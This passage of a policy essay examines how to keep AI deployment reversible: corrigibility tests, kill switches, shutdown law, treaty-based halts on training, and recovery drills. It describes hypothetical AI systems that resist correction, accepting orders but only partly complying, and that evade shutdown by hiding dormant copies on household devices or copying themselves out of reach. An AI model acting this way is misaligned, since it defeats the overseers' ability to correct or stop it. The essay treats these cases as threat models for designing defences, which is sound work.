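Testers could check the scores by running simulated missions and then trying to undo everything the agents had done. If missions that scored 0.2 took as long to undo as missions that scored 0.8, the scores would be wrong. An enemy could exploit the safeguards, for example by feeding agents false data that made them pause at a critical time. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them.

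A separate part of Sahoo's scheme tests whether people can still correct an agent. Operators occasionally send it small, harmless corrections that it cannot tell apart from ordinary orders, then compare the change in its behaviour with the change they intended. An agent can fail this test even if it accepts every order in words. In the imaginary mission, the commander tells a drone to ignore a false target. The drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4.

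### Shutting systems down in an emergency

Since any of these limits might fail, governments also need to be able to respond. RAND found gaps in detection and containment, and no clear trigger for a response. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and openly published models are hard to monitor. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. RAND recommends that developers agree in advance on how to escalate an emergency and practise regularly.

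Some preparation for AI emergencies has begun. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior US officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. AI companies have also been planning for the "day after", but the plans Curi (2026) describes in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* are for a public backlash. People also need to practise carrying out the decisions rehearsed in exercises like RAND's.

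Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers against accidental loss of control, meaning automatic devices that disconnect a system when some measurement passes a preset limit, like the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They are meant to be easy to reset and to disconnect the system by default if someone tampers with them. Engineers could test them by tripping them on purpose, timing the response and counting false alarms. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare such devices to the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants already use.

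Stopping a system that resists requires escalating measures. Officials authorise these one at a time and keep them in place until they are sure the threat has gone. Gruetzemacher's three severity classes determine how far the measures may extend, from a single data centre (Class 0) to whole networks (Class 1) to power and industry (Class 2). Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would require very strong evidence for them, but accepts that it may not be available quickly.

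Officials can contain an AI system without eliminating it, and if any part of it survives, they may face the same problem again when they restore the network. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. A realistic drill would therefore include dormant copies that the organisers hid beforehand. The response team would succeed only if none of the copies restarted after the network came back.

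The main objection is that a shutdown may do more damage than officials will accept. Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure becomes justified when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would do. This rule works only if officials count future damage. Suppose disconnecting a country's networks would cost $50 billion, and an AI system has done $5 billion of damage so far. Officials who counted only past damage would wait. But if there is a 10% chance that the system will do a further $2 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $200 billion, four times the cost of disconnecting.

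Even then, they might hesitate to accept a certain loss to prevent an uncertain one. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns cheaper by protecting supplies of food, medicine and power. In this example, disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of the $2 trillion loss is above 2.5%. If preparation cut the cost of disconnecting to $10 billion, that threshold would fall to 0.5%. McEachran (2026) points out in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that businesses would have to prepare too, since a kill switch could disrupt everyday work around the world.

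A US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). In September, California's governor told state agencies to advance plans for a similar power (China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026)). By late November, neither proposal had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

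Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators might keep it going. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own power after being disconnected from the grid. If a company refused to act, officials' most realistic option would be to seek a shutdown through the courts. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

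A drill could measure that part directly. A judge, a data centre operator and an electricity company would act out a shutdown order at a real data centre, and observers would time how long it took for every machine, including the backup generators, to stop.

A system running in several countries would be harder to stop. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests preparing procedures that international bodies can use without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

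### Being able to halt AI development

While an emergency shutdown stops an existing system, a halt in development would prevent anyone from building a more dangerous one and preserve the option of building it later. Two 2025 papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what a halt would require.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools that governments might need and grades how ready each one is. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means putting the tool into practice would take significant effort, and "low" means the tool has no working prototype.

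| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Chips that can prove where they are | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |

Every plan they examined requires substantial control over AI chips, and most also rely on at least one tool with low readiness. They urge governments to start tracking chips soon, because tracking will become harder as chips spread. Limits on publishing powerful models also have to come first, because governments can fairly easily shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but it may be impossible to shut down one that has spread to personal computers.

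*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training any AI model using more than 10^24 calculations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would cover new models trained at that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 high-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

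The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

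A limit on training is enough only if nobody has yet trained a system that is dangerous to run. Otherwise, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues say inspectors would also need to do this once AI could do much of the work of AI research. METR has since concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for this capability by July 2026. A halt that began now might therefore need more intrusive controls than the treaty describes.

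Before agreeing to ban AI training runs, two governments could test whether their monitoring would detect violations. Each would disguise some permitted training runs as ordinary use of AI, and the other's inspectors would try to find them. The governments would have some reason to trust the monitoring if inspectors found 19 out of 20 runs, but if they found only 11, a ban would mostly restrain governments that chose to comply.

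Even good monitoring would not stop a country from openly breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep the benefits of today's AI, but a government that withdrew could then resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay training by a decade or more. Making the halt easier to reverse therefore makes it easier to break. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for either version.

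A halt could also entrench power. The treaty would start with a council of two governments, which would oversee the world's AI chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They recommend narrow powers, shared international control and transparency.

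Their comparison is a reason to prefer a halt to a race, but it does not show that anyone could remove the council later. The treaty would end once certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in making AI safe, but the governments that benefited from the treaty might never agree that they had been met. An automatic end date would avoid that problem, but it might lift the halt when it was most needed. As a compromise, the council's powers could lapse unless a broader group of countries voted to renew them.

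Anyone proposing such a body should have to say who could overrule it, how long that would take, and what would still work afterwards, just as someone deploying AI should. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding stronger controls in stages, which would give other countries time to find out the answers.

### Institutions that can change course

Halting AI development would do little for a hospital that already depended on its existing AI. That kind of dependence stays reversible only if institutions can undo their decisions to use AI.

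One way to keep outcomes reversible is to introduce AI in stages. A hospital group might use a new system in one hospital for a year while the others kept the old method, so it would still have staff who knew it. But a small trial can easily miss rare failures. If a system makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial may also end before staff begin to lose their skills.

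An expiry date, such as three years, on permission to use an AI system means that supporters have to argue for keeping the system, instead of critics having to argue for removing it. But the date means little if the institution cannot manage without the system. An auditor could check how often permissions have lapsed and whether services continued afterwards. If a ministry had renewed all 60 of its AI permissions unchanged, the auditor might ask it to suspend one for a week.

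Tran describes two imaginary hospitals. In the first, a committee can order the hospital to stop using an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the second, switching to another system would be easy, but nobody has to consider evidence that the current one is faulty. To be able to change course, an institution needs both a workable alternative and an authority that must respond to evidence and can act on it.

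Tran considers a contractual right to leave, or a list of other suppliers, weak evidence that an alternative is workable. The evidence is stronger if the hospital has tested moving its data, paid for a continuity plan and kept people with the necessary expertise. Requiring staff to do some of the work unaided could help maintain that expertise. To check the authority, investigators could trace a real warning from the person who raised it to the decision that followed. A change of supplier alone would prove little, since the hospital might have switched to get a lower price.

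Keeping alternatives costs money, and Tran accepts that institutions cannot remove every dependency. A hospital that pays for both an AI system and a fallback may lose out to one that pays only for the system, through the same competitive pressure that weakens limits on AI. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every hospital to have a fallback, just as building codes require fire exits.

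### What recovery drills could settle

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends that organisations rehearse important work both without their AI tools and with tools that give poor results. Such drills could measure how long it takes to stop an AI system and how long it takes to restore the service without it.

Restoring a service can mean several things, so organisers have to choose in advance the minimum level that counts as restored. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) examines when a factory hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, can resume limited but valid production. This may be long before everything works again. A hospital might similarly aim to reopen its emergency department first.

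Organisers also have to decide when to start timing a drill. Timing from the shutdown order would leave out any delay in noticing the problem, which was 11 days in the Hugging Face break-in. It would be better to plant a fault without telling the staff and start timing then.

People could agree on test results without agreeing on what irreversible loss of control means. Suppose a test shows that a tax office takes four hours to stop its AI system and 25 days to restore basic service, at a cost of $30 million. One official might think anything over a week is too slow, while another might accept 60 days. Both should be concerned if restoring service takes 40 days the following year.

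A shutdown test would have to measure both how long engineers take to stop a system and how long the system takes to copy itself out of their reach. If shutdown takes nine hours and copying takes six, the engineers will be too late. They will still be too late if they cut shutdown time to five hours but the next model can copy itself in two. Testers would therefore have to repeat both measurements, on an isolated network, whenever a new model came out.

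Results from one institution may not hold when many need help at once. Suppose a hospital can restore its service in two days by borrowing ten of the region's 60 technicians. If 40 hospitals lose the same AI system on the same day, only six can recover at a time, and the last will be without its service for two weeks. Organisers could find such bottlenecks by running a few drills at the same time, or by asking every hospital which outside help it is counting on.

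Drills are better at showing that people can recover than that they cannot. A successful drill proves that recovery was possible under its conditions, though a system that resisted might make it much harder. An unsuccessful drill is less conclusive, because organisers have to end it before patients come to harm. If they switch the AI back on after three days, they learn only that the hospital did not recover within that time, and it might have recovered on the fourth day or never.
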